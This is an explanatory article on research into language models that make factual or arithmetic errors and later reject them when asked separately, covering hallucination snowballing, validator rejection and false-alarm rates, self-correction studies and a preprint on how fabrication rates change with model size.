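# When Language Models Reject Errors They Generated Themselves

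## What does it mean for a language model to reject its own error?

A large language model is a program that continues text. People use the same model both to answer questions and to judge whether answers are correct. A model may state something false and then call that statement false when a user asks about it separately. Research on this behavior goes back at least to 2022. The behavior bears on whether a model in some sense "knew better" when it made the error, and on whether someone who cannot check an answer can learn anything from the model's own judgment of it.

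Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number. GPT-4 said it is not, because 13 × 745 = 9677. Both the answer and the reason were wrong, since 9677 is prime and 13 × 745 is 9685. When the researchers asked in a new session whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 correctly said no.

In this example, GPT-4 contradicted its claim that 13 × 745 = 9677 by saying that 13 does not divide 9677. It rejected its reason for calling 9677 composite but not the answer itself, since a number that 13 does not divide may still have other factors.

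How can one model produce both? A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, the user's and its own, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. If *x* is the prompt and *y*₁, *y*₂, … *y*ₙ are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is

p(*y*₁ | *x*) · p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) · … · p(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁).

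When GPT-4 wrote "13 × 745", the text it was continuing already contained its claim that 9677 is not prime. In the new session, only the question about 13 came before the verdict. The two results can disagree even if the model's weights (the numbers that training fixes) are identical. Random sampling doesn't explain the false factorisation, since Zhang and colleagues had the model take the most probable token at every step.

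A *session* is one continuous context, and a new session contains nothing the model wrote in earlier ones. The *generator* is the model when prompted to answer a question, and the *validator* is the same model when prompted to judge whether a given answer or claim is correct.

### Where the evidence comes from

In the 9677 case, the model judges a claim that it made in an earlier session while answering the original question. Checking such a claim is usually easier than answering the original question. Testing whether 13 divides 9677 takes one division, while establishing that 9677 is prime takes a couple of dozen, so a correct verdict on the claim is weak evidence that the model could have answered the original question.

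Other experiments give the generator's answer to the validator and check whether the validator accepts it. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from September 2023. ChatGPT correctly answered "15" when asked what 7 + 8 is, but answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15 is true or false, so the mistake was in the validator's verdict. In the paper's tests, GPT-4 was consistent in only 76% of cases. A conflict between answer and verdict shows that one of them is wrong, but finding out which requires an independent answer key.

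A validator's verdict can be a probability instead of a yes or no. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They then measured the probability that the model assigned to the letter standing for "True", which they call *P(True)*. A researcher who needs a yes-or-no verdict can count anything above 0.5 as acceptance.

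Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text, instead of its words. A *probe* is a small classifier that they train on those activations to predict something, in this case whether an answer is correct, using answers already marked right or wrong. The prediction comes from the probe and is never stated by the model, so a probe can separate right answers from wrong ones even where the model's stated verdicts do not, though what this implies about the model is a separate question.

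Language models typically have no explicit way of telling whether they or someone else wrote a piece of text, as Kadavath and colleagues point out, and this complicates all of these methods. When a model "rejects its own error" in a new session, only the experimenter knows whose error it was.

### Rejection rate and false-alarm rate

Each answer that a model produces and then judges falls into one of four cells.

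| | Validator accepts | Validator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | correct acceptance | false alarm |
| **Answer is wrong** | missed error | correct rejection |

The *rejection rate* is the share of wrong answers that the validator judges wrong: correct rejections divided by the whole bottom row. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of right answers that it judges wrong: false alarms divided by the whole top row. Both definitions work equally well for claims inside an answer. (Much of the literature calls the rejection rate "true negative rate", or "recall" of errors, and reports "true positive rate" or "specificity" where this would be one minus the false-alarm rate.)

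Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Four imaginary validators might then do the following.

| Validator | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Rejection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of rejected answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminates fairly well | 32 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 80% | 10% | 32 of 38 (84%) |
| Rejects everything | 40 of 40 | 60 of 60 | 100% | 100% | 40 of 100 (40%) |
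| Tosses a coin | 20 of 40 | 30 of 60 | 50% | 50% | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Accepts everything | 0 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 0% | 0% | no rejections |

The validator that rejects everything has a perfect rejection rate and is useless. Before hearing its verdict, a user knows that 40% of the answers are wrong, and a rejection leaves that figure exactly where it was. The general rule is

odds that a rejected answer is wrong = odds that any answer is wrong × (rejection rate ÷ false-alarm rate).

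The validator in the top row has a ratio of 8, which turns odds of 40 to 60 into 32 to 6. When the two rates are equal, the ratio is 1 and the verdict provides no information, however high the rejection rate is.

This has misled people in practice. In July 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* tested the March and June versions of GPT-4 on whether numbers were prime, and found that the June version did much worse. An essay, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that every number in the test was prime, so the test could not distinguish skill from always giving the same answer. A later version of the study added 500 composite numbers. If we treat each reply as a verdict on the claim "this number is prime", the June model rejected the claim for 499 of the 500 composites (a rejection rate of 99.8%) and for 488 of the 500 primes (a false-alarm rate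 of 97.6%).

The March model looks far better by the same count, since it rejected 352 of 500 composites and only 9 of 500 primes. But in the essay's own test, on composites with no factor below 30, it almost always guessed "prime". The results probably differ because Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random, so many were even or otherwise easy to spot. A rejection rate therefore also depends on which errors are in the sample.

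The 500 primes in the study by Chen and colleagues came from the same set as the 9677 example. Because every number in that set is prime, "no" is always the correct reply when a model is asked whether a proposed factor divides one of them, and Zhang and colleagues report no false-alarm rate. GPT-4's two replies are consistent with a model that tests divisibility well, but also with one that leans towards "no" when asked about a large number. Asking whether 13 divides 9685, which it does, would be one way to start distinguishing these explanations.

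More recent systems show the same failure in another setting. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that models write to check whether an agent has completed a task, which is related to self-judgement but not the same. In one batch, between 68 and 75 of the 222 programs in each condition rejected every case, right or wrong, and those programs produced 93.3–95.5% of all the false rejections. An overall false-rejection rate of 30%, for example, might therefore come from a validator that is slightly unreliable on every task, or from one that is excellent on most tasks and useless on the rest.

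The opposite bias, toward accepting answers, is at least as common when models act as judges. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of solutions to difficult mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled the overwhelming majority of steps "Correct", whichever model had written them. It therefore raised few false alarms but was poor at detecting errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found a similar bias across 30 pairings of a model with a dataset of medical image questions. The odds of a mistaken verdict were about 56 times higher when the answer under review was wrong than when it was right. A single accuracy figure for the validator would hide this bias, especially if most of the answers were right.

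The simplest measure of consistency is how often a model approves what it just wrote, but a validator that approves everything would get a perfect score. Li and colleagues guard against this by sometimes asking the generator for a deliberately wrong answer, which a consistent validator has to reject. On other tasks, they give the validator two options in random order.

### Rejecting, correcting and doubting

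Rejecting an answer only requires recognizing that it is wrong, while correcting it also requires finding the right one. When GPT-4 rejects the claim that 13 divides 9677, it removes a bad argument but does not answer the original question.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) reports results on 500 school mathematics problems in which the model that detected far more of its own errors did not correct more of them. GPT-3.5 judged 137 of its 168 wrong solutions incorrect (81.5%), but reached the right answer in only 45 of them (26.8%) when prompted to check and correct its work. Claude 3 Haiku judged only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions incorrect (10.1%) but corrected 43 (29.1%). The request for a correction was a separate prompt, so a model could solve the problem again and reach the right answer without having judged the old one wrong. The study is a small preprint on old models,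 and it doesn't report how often they judged correct solutions incorrect, so GPT-3.5's 81.5% could reflect an ability to recognize errors or a tendency to reject solutions whether or not they are right.

*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) studied somewhat newer models as they revised answers, either after reviewing their own work or after seeing answers from other copies of themselves. Across 14 combinations of model, benchmark and method, the revised answer was wrong in 53–94% of cases. In this paper, "detection" means only that the answer changed. The model may never have stated a verdict, and the change may be noise, so the figure is better evidence of how hard correction is than of how well models reject their errors.

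Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, gave models the true location of the mistake in a chain of reasoning, and performance improved on all five tasks. In Li's experiment, the models had to find the location themselves, and correction got worse (from 26.8% to 15.5% for GPT-3.5). The source of the location seems the most natural explanation for the difference, although the tasks and models also differed.

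Acting on rejections can also do harm. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models checked and revised their answers over several rounds. As the rounds went on, they flagged more of their wrong answers but also more of their right ones, drifting towards the validator that rejects everything. Three checking methods of different strictness shifted the balance between the rejection rate and the false-alarm rate, but under each of them the model spoiled a larger share of its initially right answers than it repaired of its initially wrong ones.

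Low confidence is also different from recognising an error. With P(True), the researcher picks the cut-off between accepting and rejecting an answer. Raising it can increase the rejection rates for both correct and incorrect answers, but never lower them. An answer with a score of 0.6 passes at a cut-off of 0.5 and fails at 0.7, though the model is the same. The choice of cut-off matters because Kadavath and colleagues found that scores for typical answers were close to 0.5 when the prompt contained no worked examples. The scores were also poorly *calibrated*, meaning that answers with a score of, say, 0.7 were not right about 70% of the time. Examples in the prompt improved the calibration. For their largest model, answers that scored above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general, so the scores were informative. But a rejection at 0.49 is hardly evidence that the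 model recognised an error, and it goes in the same cell of the table as a rejection at 0.02.

A model can also have low confidence before it has an answer to reject. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict the probability that they would answer a given question correctly, called P(IK) for "I know". Because P(IK) is based on the question, it would be the same whether the model then answered correctly or incorrectly.

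## Why do models defend wrong answers with claims they can recognise as false?

Zhang and colleagues put 1,500 questions, including the one about 9677, to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 in April and May 2023. For the version that appeared at the ICML conference in 2024, they added LLaMA2-70B-chat, which anyone can download from Meta. They argue that a model picks its answer before doing the work the question requires, then writes a justification to fit. A *snowballed claim* is a false claim that a model makes to support its earlier wrong answer, but identifies as false in a new session.

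### Three sets of 500 questions

In one set, the question is whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, and the correct answer is always "yes". In another, the question is whether any US senator ever represented a given state and attended a given college, and the correct answer is always "no". In the remaining set, the prompt lists 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, and the question is whether a series of flights leads from one city to another. The correct answer is again always "no".

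The researchers fixed the correct answers so that a wrong answer would usually come with a specific claim to check. A model that wrongly calls a prime number composite will usually name factors, and a model that wrongly says there was such a senator will usually name him. Wrongly calling a composite number prime would not produce a claim that is as easy to check. ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave a justification for every wrong answer.

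GPT-3.5 extracted the factors or the senator's name from each wrong answer. The researchers checked 30 extractions of each kind and found no mistakes. In a new session, they then asked the model about each factor separately ("Is 9791 divisible by 13? Answer with either Yes or No"). For each senator, they asked whether he had represented the state and whether he had attended the college. For the flights, the researchers read the routes themselves to find the flight that did not exist or did not connect, then asked about it with the full list in the prompt again. In one example, GPT-4 had proposed a route from city F to city I through H, K, G and B. Four of the five flights were on the list, but the one from K to G was invented. When asked in a new session, GPT-4 answered that there was no direct flight from K to G.

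| Question set | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | LLaMA2-70B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes: wrong answers | 339 of 500 | 374 of 500 | 248 of 500 |
| Primes: false claims rejected | 125 (37%) | 346 (93%) | 215 (87%) |
| Senators: wrong answers | 153 of 500 | 435 of 500 | 265 of 500 |
| Senators: false claims rejected | 98 (64%) | 323 (74%) | 257 (97%) |
| Flights: wrong answers | 410 of 500 | 442 of 500 | 487 of 500 |
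| Flights: false claims rejected | 396 (97%) | 417 (94%) | 474 (97%) |

Averaged over the three sets, ChatGPT answered 39.87% of the questions correctly, GPT-4 16.6% and LLaMA2 33.3%. The average rejection rates were 67%, 87% and 94%. (The 67% is slightly uncertain, because the paper prints 68.6% for ChatGPT's senators where its own count, 98 of 153, gives 64%.)

ChatGPT's average combines very different results. It rejected nearly all of its invented flights but accepted most of its false factors, and Zhang and colleagues do not count an accepted claim as snowballed. GPT-4 also accepted some of its false claims. It falsely said that Willis Smith, a senator from North Carolina, had attended Dartmouth College, and repeated this when asked in a new session. This looks like an ordinary false belief, if "belief" is the right word.

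GPT-4 did worse than ChatGPT overall, which surprised the researchers, and *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) claims in its title that hallucinations snowball faster in bigger models. But when all the questions in a set have the same right answer, a model can score worse simply because it is biased towards a wrong one.

### Answering before working it out

GPT-4 gave "Yes" or "No" as its first token in 95.67% of cases, and ChatGPT did so in 98.40%. In most of the other cases, the answer came within a few tokens, as in a reply that opened by saying there was no record of such a senator. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models picked up this order from people, who often answer a yes/no question before explaining.

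Once the model has written "No", it has to give a divisor of 9677 to justify that answer, but 9677 is prime. It can retract the answer, leave it unexplained or write something false. GPT-4 had the same problem again after writing "13 ×", because no whole number completes the product. It wrote 745, which is close to the true quotient of about 744.4. For 10733 it wrote 3 × 3577, which is 10731. These near misses suggest that GPT-4 did a rough division while writing, but only after it had written the divisor.

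Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why models don't retract wrong answers, both to do with training, but test neither. First, a language model learns to continue text that people wrote, so its training data contains few of its own mistakes and it is rarely trained to continue after one. Second, published text rarely preserves the drafts in which a writer made an error and took it back, so the training data contains few wrong answers followed by corrections.

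Models tend to stay consistent with their first answer, but they don't always do so. GPT-4 sometimes admitted its mistake and revised its answer, in what the researchers describe as a limited number of cases. Chen and colleagues found that the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 could give an explanation that contradicted its first token instead of defending it. Asked to think step by step about whether 17077 is prime, it wrote "No", then reasoned correctly and concluded that the number is prime. The reply still counted as wrong.

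### How much can a model compute in one step?

Zhang and colleagues argue that for two of the three sets, the model can't work out the right answer before its first token, which is why answering early can do harm. Their argument uses a theorem by William Merrill, who is one of the paper's authors, and Ashish Sabharwal.

These models, called transformers, process text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer does a lot of work in parallel, but the number of layers does not grow with the question's length or difficulty. According to the theorem, such a model can, in a single step, solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are roughly the problems that a fixed number of parallel rounds can solve, whatever the size of the input. Counting votes is an example, since many people can each count a pile at the same time. Following a chain of flights is much harder to divide up, because nobody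 knows where the third flight starts until they know where the second one ended.

Deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network is one of the hardest problems in another class, L, which contains every problem a computer can solve with very little working memory. If TC⁰ contained this problem, it would contain all of L. Most theorists doubt that, but nobody has proved it false. The case that primality testing lies outside TC⁰ is weaker. Zhang and colleagues point out that any problem in TC⁰ must also be in L. This excludes primality testing only if we assume that it needs more memory than L allows.

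A bigger problem with applying the theorem to these questions is that it concerns inputs that can grow without limit and, as the paper notes in a footnote, holds only above some level of difficulty. The flight questions all use the same small network, which in the printed example consists of two separate groups of seven cities with no route longer than two flights. There are only about 2,100 primes between 1,000 and 20,000, and a large model could in principle memorise them. So the theorem explains why such questions become hard to answer in a single step as they grow, but it does not show that GPT-4 was unable to answer these ones.

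Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 an equal mix of prime and composite numbers and asked whether each was prime, requesting only a yes or no. The March version got 59.6% right and the June version got 51.0%, while random guessing would get 50%.

The theorem does not cover the senator questions. Deciding whether any senator from New Hampshire attended a given college means recalling facts about each of them, which a model could in principle do in parallel. GPT-4 still got 87% of those questions wrong, a higher share than for the primes. Apparently, a question only has to be hard for the model to answer immediately, whether or not there is a mathematical reason for the difficulty.

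Lack of computation doesn't explain error rates this high either. A model that could not work out the answer and picked at random would be wrong half the time, but GPT-4 was wrong 83% of the time. It tended to answer "no" on the primes and "yes" on the senators and flights, and the correct answer in each set was the opposite. The results of Chen and colleagues fit this. If the March version got about a quarter of the primes right, as GPT-4 did for Zhang and colleagues, it must have got about 94% of the composites right to average 59.6%. This calculation is rough because the prompts differed, but it would mean that the model called most numbers composite whether or not they were. The accuracy of 16.6% therefore reflects both GPT-4's inability to answer at once and its bias towards one answer, and should not be read as its skill at these tasks.

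### What happens when the answer comes first?

*Order Matters in Hallucination* (Xie, 2024) compares the answers models give when they state the answer before the reasoning with those they give when they reason first. It looks at a mistake that was then common, in which models such as GPT-4o said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and then defended the claim. A Claude model got the comparison right when asked normally but wrong when told to answer first. In a small test on GPT-3.5, the two orders led to different answers for 7 of 30 questions.

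*Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison. Qwen2.5-7B, which writes from left to right as GPT-4 does, lost up to 67% of its accuracy when it had to answer first. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, answering first left it right only about 23% of the time. LLaDA, a *diffusion* language model of similar size, lost at most 14%. It starts with a reply made of blanks and fills them in over many steps, usually beginning with the tokens it is most confident about, so an answer placed first in the reply can be among the last things it fills in. LLaDA had filled in its answer by about step 10 of 256 on the easiest arithmetic problems, and by about step 203 on the hardest. When the researchers forced it to work from left to right, the hardest answers appeared at about step 13.

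This is what we would expect from early commitment, but Qwen and LLaDA also differ in their training. Dream, a diffusion model initialised from the weights of a left-to-right model, fell in between, with a loss of up to 46%. Committing later did not guarantee a correct answer either, since LLaDA got only one of the hardest problems right.

*Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) complicates the contrast further. When the reply had a one-token slot for the answer, Dream and two LLaDA models filled it in very early, even though they could have left it until last. Delaying the answer improved accuracy more than an equivalent delay to a token in the reasoning. This comparison separates the effect of the answer's timing from the general effect of interfering with the model. A one-token slot is similar to the "Yes" or "No" that opened GPT-4's replies.

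Answering first can also help. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports that when a model had to choose between statements about an image, putting the answer before the justification changed 39 of 500 choices, repairing 29 errors and introducing 8. The paper suggests that the model's reasoning about a wrong option had been influencing its choice. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues, who expect answering first to do harm only when a question needs several steps. When the model can answer directly from the image, reasoning first gives it more chances to reach a false conclusion.

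These experiments support the idea that premature answers are often worse. None of them asked the model to judge its supporting claims in a new session, so they provide little evidence about the second half of the explanation, that a wrong answer causes the model to make false claims it would otherwise reject.

### Attempts to prevent snowballing

If the model errs because it answers too early, asking it to reason first should help. Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to each question. The model then makes another pass through its layers for each token of reasoning, and each pass can use the results of earlier ones.

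| Model | Wrong answers, original prompt | Wrong answers, step by step | Step-by-step errors with a snowballed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 902 of 1,500 | 141 of 1,500 | 123 (87%) |
| GPT-4 | 1,251 of 1,500 | 58 of 1,500 | 55 (95%) |
| LLaMA2-70B-chat | 1,000 of 1,500 | 1,003 of 1,500 | 937 (93%) |

GPT-4's errors fell by 95%, and both OpenAI models answered every senator question correctly. LLaMA2 made fewer errors on the senator and flight questions, but its errors on the prime questions rose from 248 to 367, which cancelled out the improvement.

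The early version of the paper stresses that snowballed claims still occurred in about 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors, but this amounts to only 55 claims, compared with 1,086 under the original prompt. The 95% does suggest that a model can build on a false step in its reasoning as well as on a wrong answer. In the middle of one reply about flights, before giving any final answer, ChatGPT said that a city had three onward flights when it had two, then chose the invented one and continued from there. In a new session, it recognised that this flight did not exist.

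The gains shrank when the questions had several parts. Zhang and colleagues asked about three numbers, three states or three pairs of cities at once, still with the step-by-step phrase. GPT-4 was wrong on 70.4% of the prime questions, 60.2% of the senator questions and 40.0% of the flight questions. Three chances to make a mistake can't explain this. With an error rate of 7.4% per number, three independent attempts would go wrong about 21% of the time, and the error rate for single senator questions had been zero. When the researchers read the replies, they found that the model was again committing itself before it reasoned. (One caution about the prime questions is that the example printed in the paper includes 2171, which is 13 × 167. If it came from the test itself, at least one question had the wrong answer marked as right.)

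Making the choice of tokens more random did not help. At a *temperature* of 0, a model always picks the most probable token, and higher temperatures make it more likely to pick others. At 0.9, GPT-4 was still wrong on 81.67% of the questions and rejected 84.87% of its false claims, both close to the figures at 0.

A method called *beam search* is more promising in principle because it extends several partial replies at once. A reply that starts with the right answer might then end up more probable than one that starts with the wrong answer and has to justify it. OpenAI's interface did not allow beam search, so Zhang and colleagues tried it only on LLaMA2, with ten partial replies at a time. Errors on the primes fell from 248 to 176 and errors on the flights from 487 to 459, but errors on the senators rose from 265 to 365, so the total stayed at exactly 1,000 of 1,500. Having to invent a justification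 did not make the wrong replies improbable enough for beam search to reject them.

### Would a lean towards "no" look the same?

On their conference poster, Zhang and colleagues conclude from the high rejection rates that the models have the knowledge to recognise the false claims. This only follows if the models also accept true claims. The rates of 67%, 87% and 94% cover only false claims, and neither the ICML paper nor its appendix reports how often the models reject true ones in any of the three sets.

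How much this matters depends on a missing number, the share of true claims that GPT-4 rejects. If GPT-4 rejected 87% of false claims and 10% of true ones, its rejection would multiply the odds that a claim is false by 8.7. If it rejected 80% of true ones, its rejection would multiply those odds by only about 1.1 and would be nearly useless as evidence.

Models can be biased towards answering "no". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models questions about legal texts, first as a choice between two named options and then as a yes/no question. In English, all five chose the negative option more often in the yes/no form. GPT-4o's negative answers rose from 1,265 to 2,145 out of 3,394. Its correct "no" answers rose by 48% and its mistaken ones by 29%, so it rejected more false statements but also more true ones. Four of the five models even said "no" more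 often when asked whether they *disagreed*, although "no" then meant agreement. The effect had no clear pattern in German or Polish, and legal texts are very different from prime numbers, so these results show only that such a bias is a realistic concern.

The worry is most serious for the primes. A model that said "no" to every question about a large number would get every prime wrong, reject every factor and appear to snowball 100% of the time. Having two factors to ask about adds to the problem, because if rejecting either one counted as recognising the error, a model answering at random would do so 75% of the time.

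In spring 2023, ChatGPT accepted its false factors in 214 of 339 cases, so it was not simply saying "no" to every question about a large number. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment in March 2024, after OpenAI had updated its models. This time ChatGPT called 473 of the 500 primes composite, up from 339, and rejected its false factors in 470 of those cases (99%, up from 37%). GPT-4 called 494 of the primes composite and rejected its factors in 478 cases. Zhang and colleagues say that the new results support their conclusions. But the rise in rejections could have come either from better arithmetic or from a greater readiness to say "no" to any question about a large number, and only questions about true factors would distinguish the two explanations.

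A constant tendency to say "no" can't explain the results on the senator and flight questions, because the model's original wrong answer to those was "yes". A bias toward "no" could still be responsible if it applied only to narrow questions about a single fact, but some of the replies count against this. GPT-4 had named John P. Hale as a senator from New Hampshire who attended the University of Pennsylvania. In new sessions, it agreed that Hale had represented New Hampshire but said that his college was Bowdoin. It accepted the true part of its claim and corrected the false part, and a habit of saying "no" could not have supplied the right college.

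The Hale example is ambiguous, though. GPT-4's original answer said that he graduated from Bowdoin and later attended the law school at Pennsylvania. Saying that his alma mater was Bowdoin doesn't strictly contradict this, since a person can attend a second university. Some of the 323 rejections in this set may therefore be disagreements about what "alma mater" covers.

The missing control would have taken little extra work. Most of the invented routes include real flights, and the model could have been asked about those in a new session, in the same words. The same check was possible for the senators' states, many of which the model probably got right.

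### Is the claim simply easier to check?

Even if the false-alarm rates turned out to be low, the verification questions would still be easier than the original ones, and not only for the primes. GPT-4 only had to look through a list of 12 flights to reject the one from K to G, whereas answering the original question required establishing that no combination of flights led to the destination. Recalling where one senator studied is also easier than going through all the senators a state has ever had.

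Much of this behaviour can be explained by verification being easier than answering the original question. GPT-4 could therefore fail the original question and pass the verification with the same knowledge. This explanation also fits the success of step-by-step prompting, which turns a hard question into a series of easy ones. On this view, the model answered wrongly because it could not reach the right answer without intermediate steps.

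The ease of looking up one flight doesn't explain why GPT-4 wrote the false claim, since the lookup was presumably just as easy when it was writing out the route with the same list in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues would say that the earlier "Yes" caused the error, but their experiment changes several things at once. In the new session, the earlier answer is gone, the model has to judge a claim instead of producing one, and the question directs it to a single fact. Any of these could explain why the model now recognises the error. Even without having committed itself to an answer, a model might write down a non-existent flight, because continuing a list of flights doesn't require checking each one, whereas answering a question about a flight does. The new session also removes any sign of who made the claim, which might have an effect too.

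Step-by-step prompting doesn't settle this either, since it both delays the answer and adds computation. A more direct test would ask the model the same verification question, in the same words, in a new session and right after its own wrong answer. If GPT-4 rejected the flight from K to G only in the new session, the earlier text would be responsible. If it rejected the flight both times, committing to an answer would not have stopped it from recognising the error, and the more likely explanation would be that nothing had prompted it to check.

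## Do larger models and reasoning models still build on their own errors?

OpenAI and Meta have since replaced the models that Zhang and colleagues tested. Most newer models still write one token at a time, so an early error can influence what follows. But many are larger, and many write out their reasoning before answering. Either change could weaken the effect.

*Reliability Scales Inversely*, a July 2026 preprint by Kushal Chakrabarti, examines the effect of model size. It covers 11 open models: six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion weights (written 0.6B and 32B), three Llama 3 models from Meta and two OLMo 3 models from the research institute Ai2. Each model wrote biographies and other long factual answers. Anthropic's Claude then split the answers into single claims, searched the web and labelled each claim supported or unsupported. Chakrabarti calls unsupported claims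 fabrications, although a claim can be true even if the search finds no evidence for it. No human checked a sample of the labels.

### Does one fabrication lead to another?

A model may get nearly everything wrong about a very obscure subject, so its errors would appear in a row whether or not one leads to the next. To reduce this problem, Chakrabarti looked separately at answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims.

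| Model | Next claim unsupported, after a supported one | Next claim unsupported, after an unsupported one | Difference | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 6 points | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 20 points | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 21 points | 1.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 21 points | 1.71 |

The relative risk is the second percentage divided by the first. It rises with each increase in model size, which is the basis for the claim that hallucinations snowball faster in bigger models. But from 1.7B upwards, the difference between the two percentages hardly changes, and the ratio keeps growing because fabrications after a supported claim become rarer. Even right after a fabrication, Qwen3-8B is less likely to fabricate again than Qwen3-0.6B is after a supported claim.

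The table doesn't show that the first fabrication causes the second. If a politician's career is well documented but her childhood is not, a model could make several false claims in a row about her childhood without one causing the next.

### Are bigger models less reliable?

The preprint's abstract says that they are. Its main evidence is what Chakrabarti calls knowledge degradation, the relative rise in unsupported claims between the start and the end of an answer. If *h*₀ is the estimated share of unsupported claims at the start and *h*₁ the share at the end,

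degradation = (*h*₁ − *h*₀) ÷ *h*₀.

The preprint gives *h*₀ and the degradation, and we can work out *h*₁ from these. These are the results on LongFact++, a set of prompts that ask for long factual answers on many subjects.

| Model | Unsupported at start | Degradation | Unsupported at end | Absolute rise | Supported overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% | 9 points | 37.1% |
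| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% | 19 points | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% | 23 points | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% | 20 points | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% | 15 points | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% | 17 points | 75.2% |

Degradation is 11 times as high for the largest Qwen3 model as for the smallest, mostly because the largest model starts with a much lower rate of unsupported claims. The absolute rise in that rate is about twice as large for the largest model as for the smallest, and it is greatest for the 4B model. Even at the end of an answer, where the decline is worst, each model makes fewer unsupported claims than the next smaller one, so the larger models are still more reliable on this benchmark.

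The 39-fold growth in degradation reported in the abstract comes from comparing Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-32B on biographies. The smaller model started at 90.1% unsupported, so it had little room to get worse, and ended at about 95%. The larger model went from 13.8% to about 45%.

Absolute rises can mislead too, because a model that starts at 63% can't rise by more than 37 points. Odds avoid both problems. Over a LongFact++ answer, the odds that a claim is unsupported multiply by about 1.5 for Qwen3-0.6B and 3.1 for Qwen3-32B, with the other sizes between 2.1 and 2.7. So the larger models seem to decline somewhat faster than the smallest one, but the gap is far smaller than 11-fold.

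The headline finding gets more support from WildHallucinations, a test on subjects that real users have asked chatbots about. Between the beginning and end of an answer, the unsupported share rose from 89% to about 92% for Qwen3-0.6B and from 45% to about 85% for Qwen3-32B, so the larger model lost most of its lead. The test used only 48 subjects, and the results are uneven (Qwen3-14B ended at about 70%). They are still a reason to trust the end of a long answer less than its beginning, whatever the model's size. The study stops at 32B, so it doesn't show whether the pattern continues in the much larger models that companies now sell.

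### What does "risk" mean here?

Chakrabarti explains the decline by comparing each model with a stronger one, called the oracle. At each step, both models give a probability to every possible next token *x*. Their disagreement about that token is

δ(*x*) = log *p*_model(*x*) − log *p*_oracle(*x*).

It is positive when the model rates the token more likely than the oracle does. The *bias* is the average of δ, weighted by the model's own probabilities, and the *risk* is the variance of δ. The two add up to the average squared disagreement:

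average of δ² = bias² + risk.

Suppose a model gives 80% to a person's true year of birth and 20% to a false one, while the oracle gives 99% and 1%. Then δ is about −0.2 for the true year and 3.0 for the false one, the bias is 0.43 and the risk is 1.65. If the oracle gave 90% and 10% instead, the bias would be 0.04 and the risk 0.11. The model's own probabilities are the same in both cases, so any quantity calculated from them alone would be the same too.

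This is why the abstract calls the failure "invisible to the model itself", but the same is true by definition of any quantity that depends on a second model, including the bias. When a model begins its first unsupported claim, its *entropy* (how widely it spreads its own probabilities) jumps, but half of the jump is gone within a token. The risk takes about three to five tokens to fall by half. Semantic entropy, a method that samples many answers and checks whether they agree about a claim, also gave scores 28–34% lower to fabrications that directly followed others than to the first in a row. A detector that relies on the model's uncertainty may therefore catch the first error and miss those that follow. However, the preprint reports no scores for supported claims in the same positions, so we can't tell how well the method separates true claims from false ones there.

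Chakrabarti then tried reducing the risk directly in six models. A program ran the oracle alongside each model. When the oracle strongly favored a token that the model underrated, the program adjusted the model's probabilities for a couple of tokens. This cut the risk, by half in the best settings, and left the bias unchanged. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35–74% (from 34.6% to 12.8% for Qwen3-8B). Attempts to increase the risk brought no such improvement in the Qwen3 and OLMo models, which is evidence that the improvement came from reducing the risk and not just from changing the probabilities.

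The method needs the stronger model at every step, and anyone who has that model could use it to write the answer. Chakrabarti calls the results an upper limit on what a practical method might achieve. They are somewhat inflated because they come from the best setting for each model, chosen after the results were known. The Qwen3 and OLMo results are based on about 20 answers per model.

### Does the earlier error cause the later one?

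The program improved the choice of later tokens but left the earlier fabrication in the text. This shows that a model can avoid further errors after making one, but not that the first error was causing the later ones.

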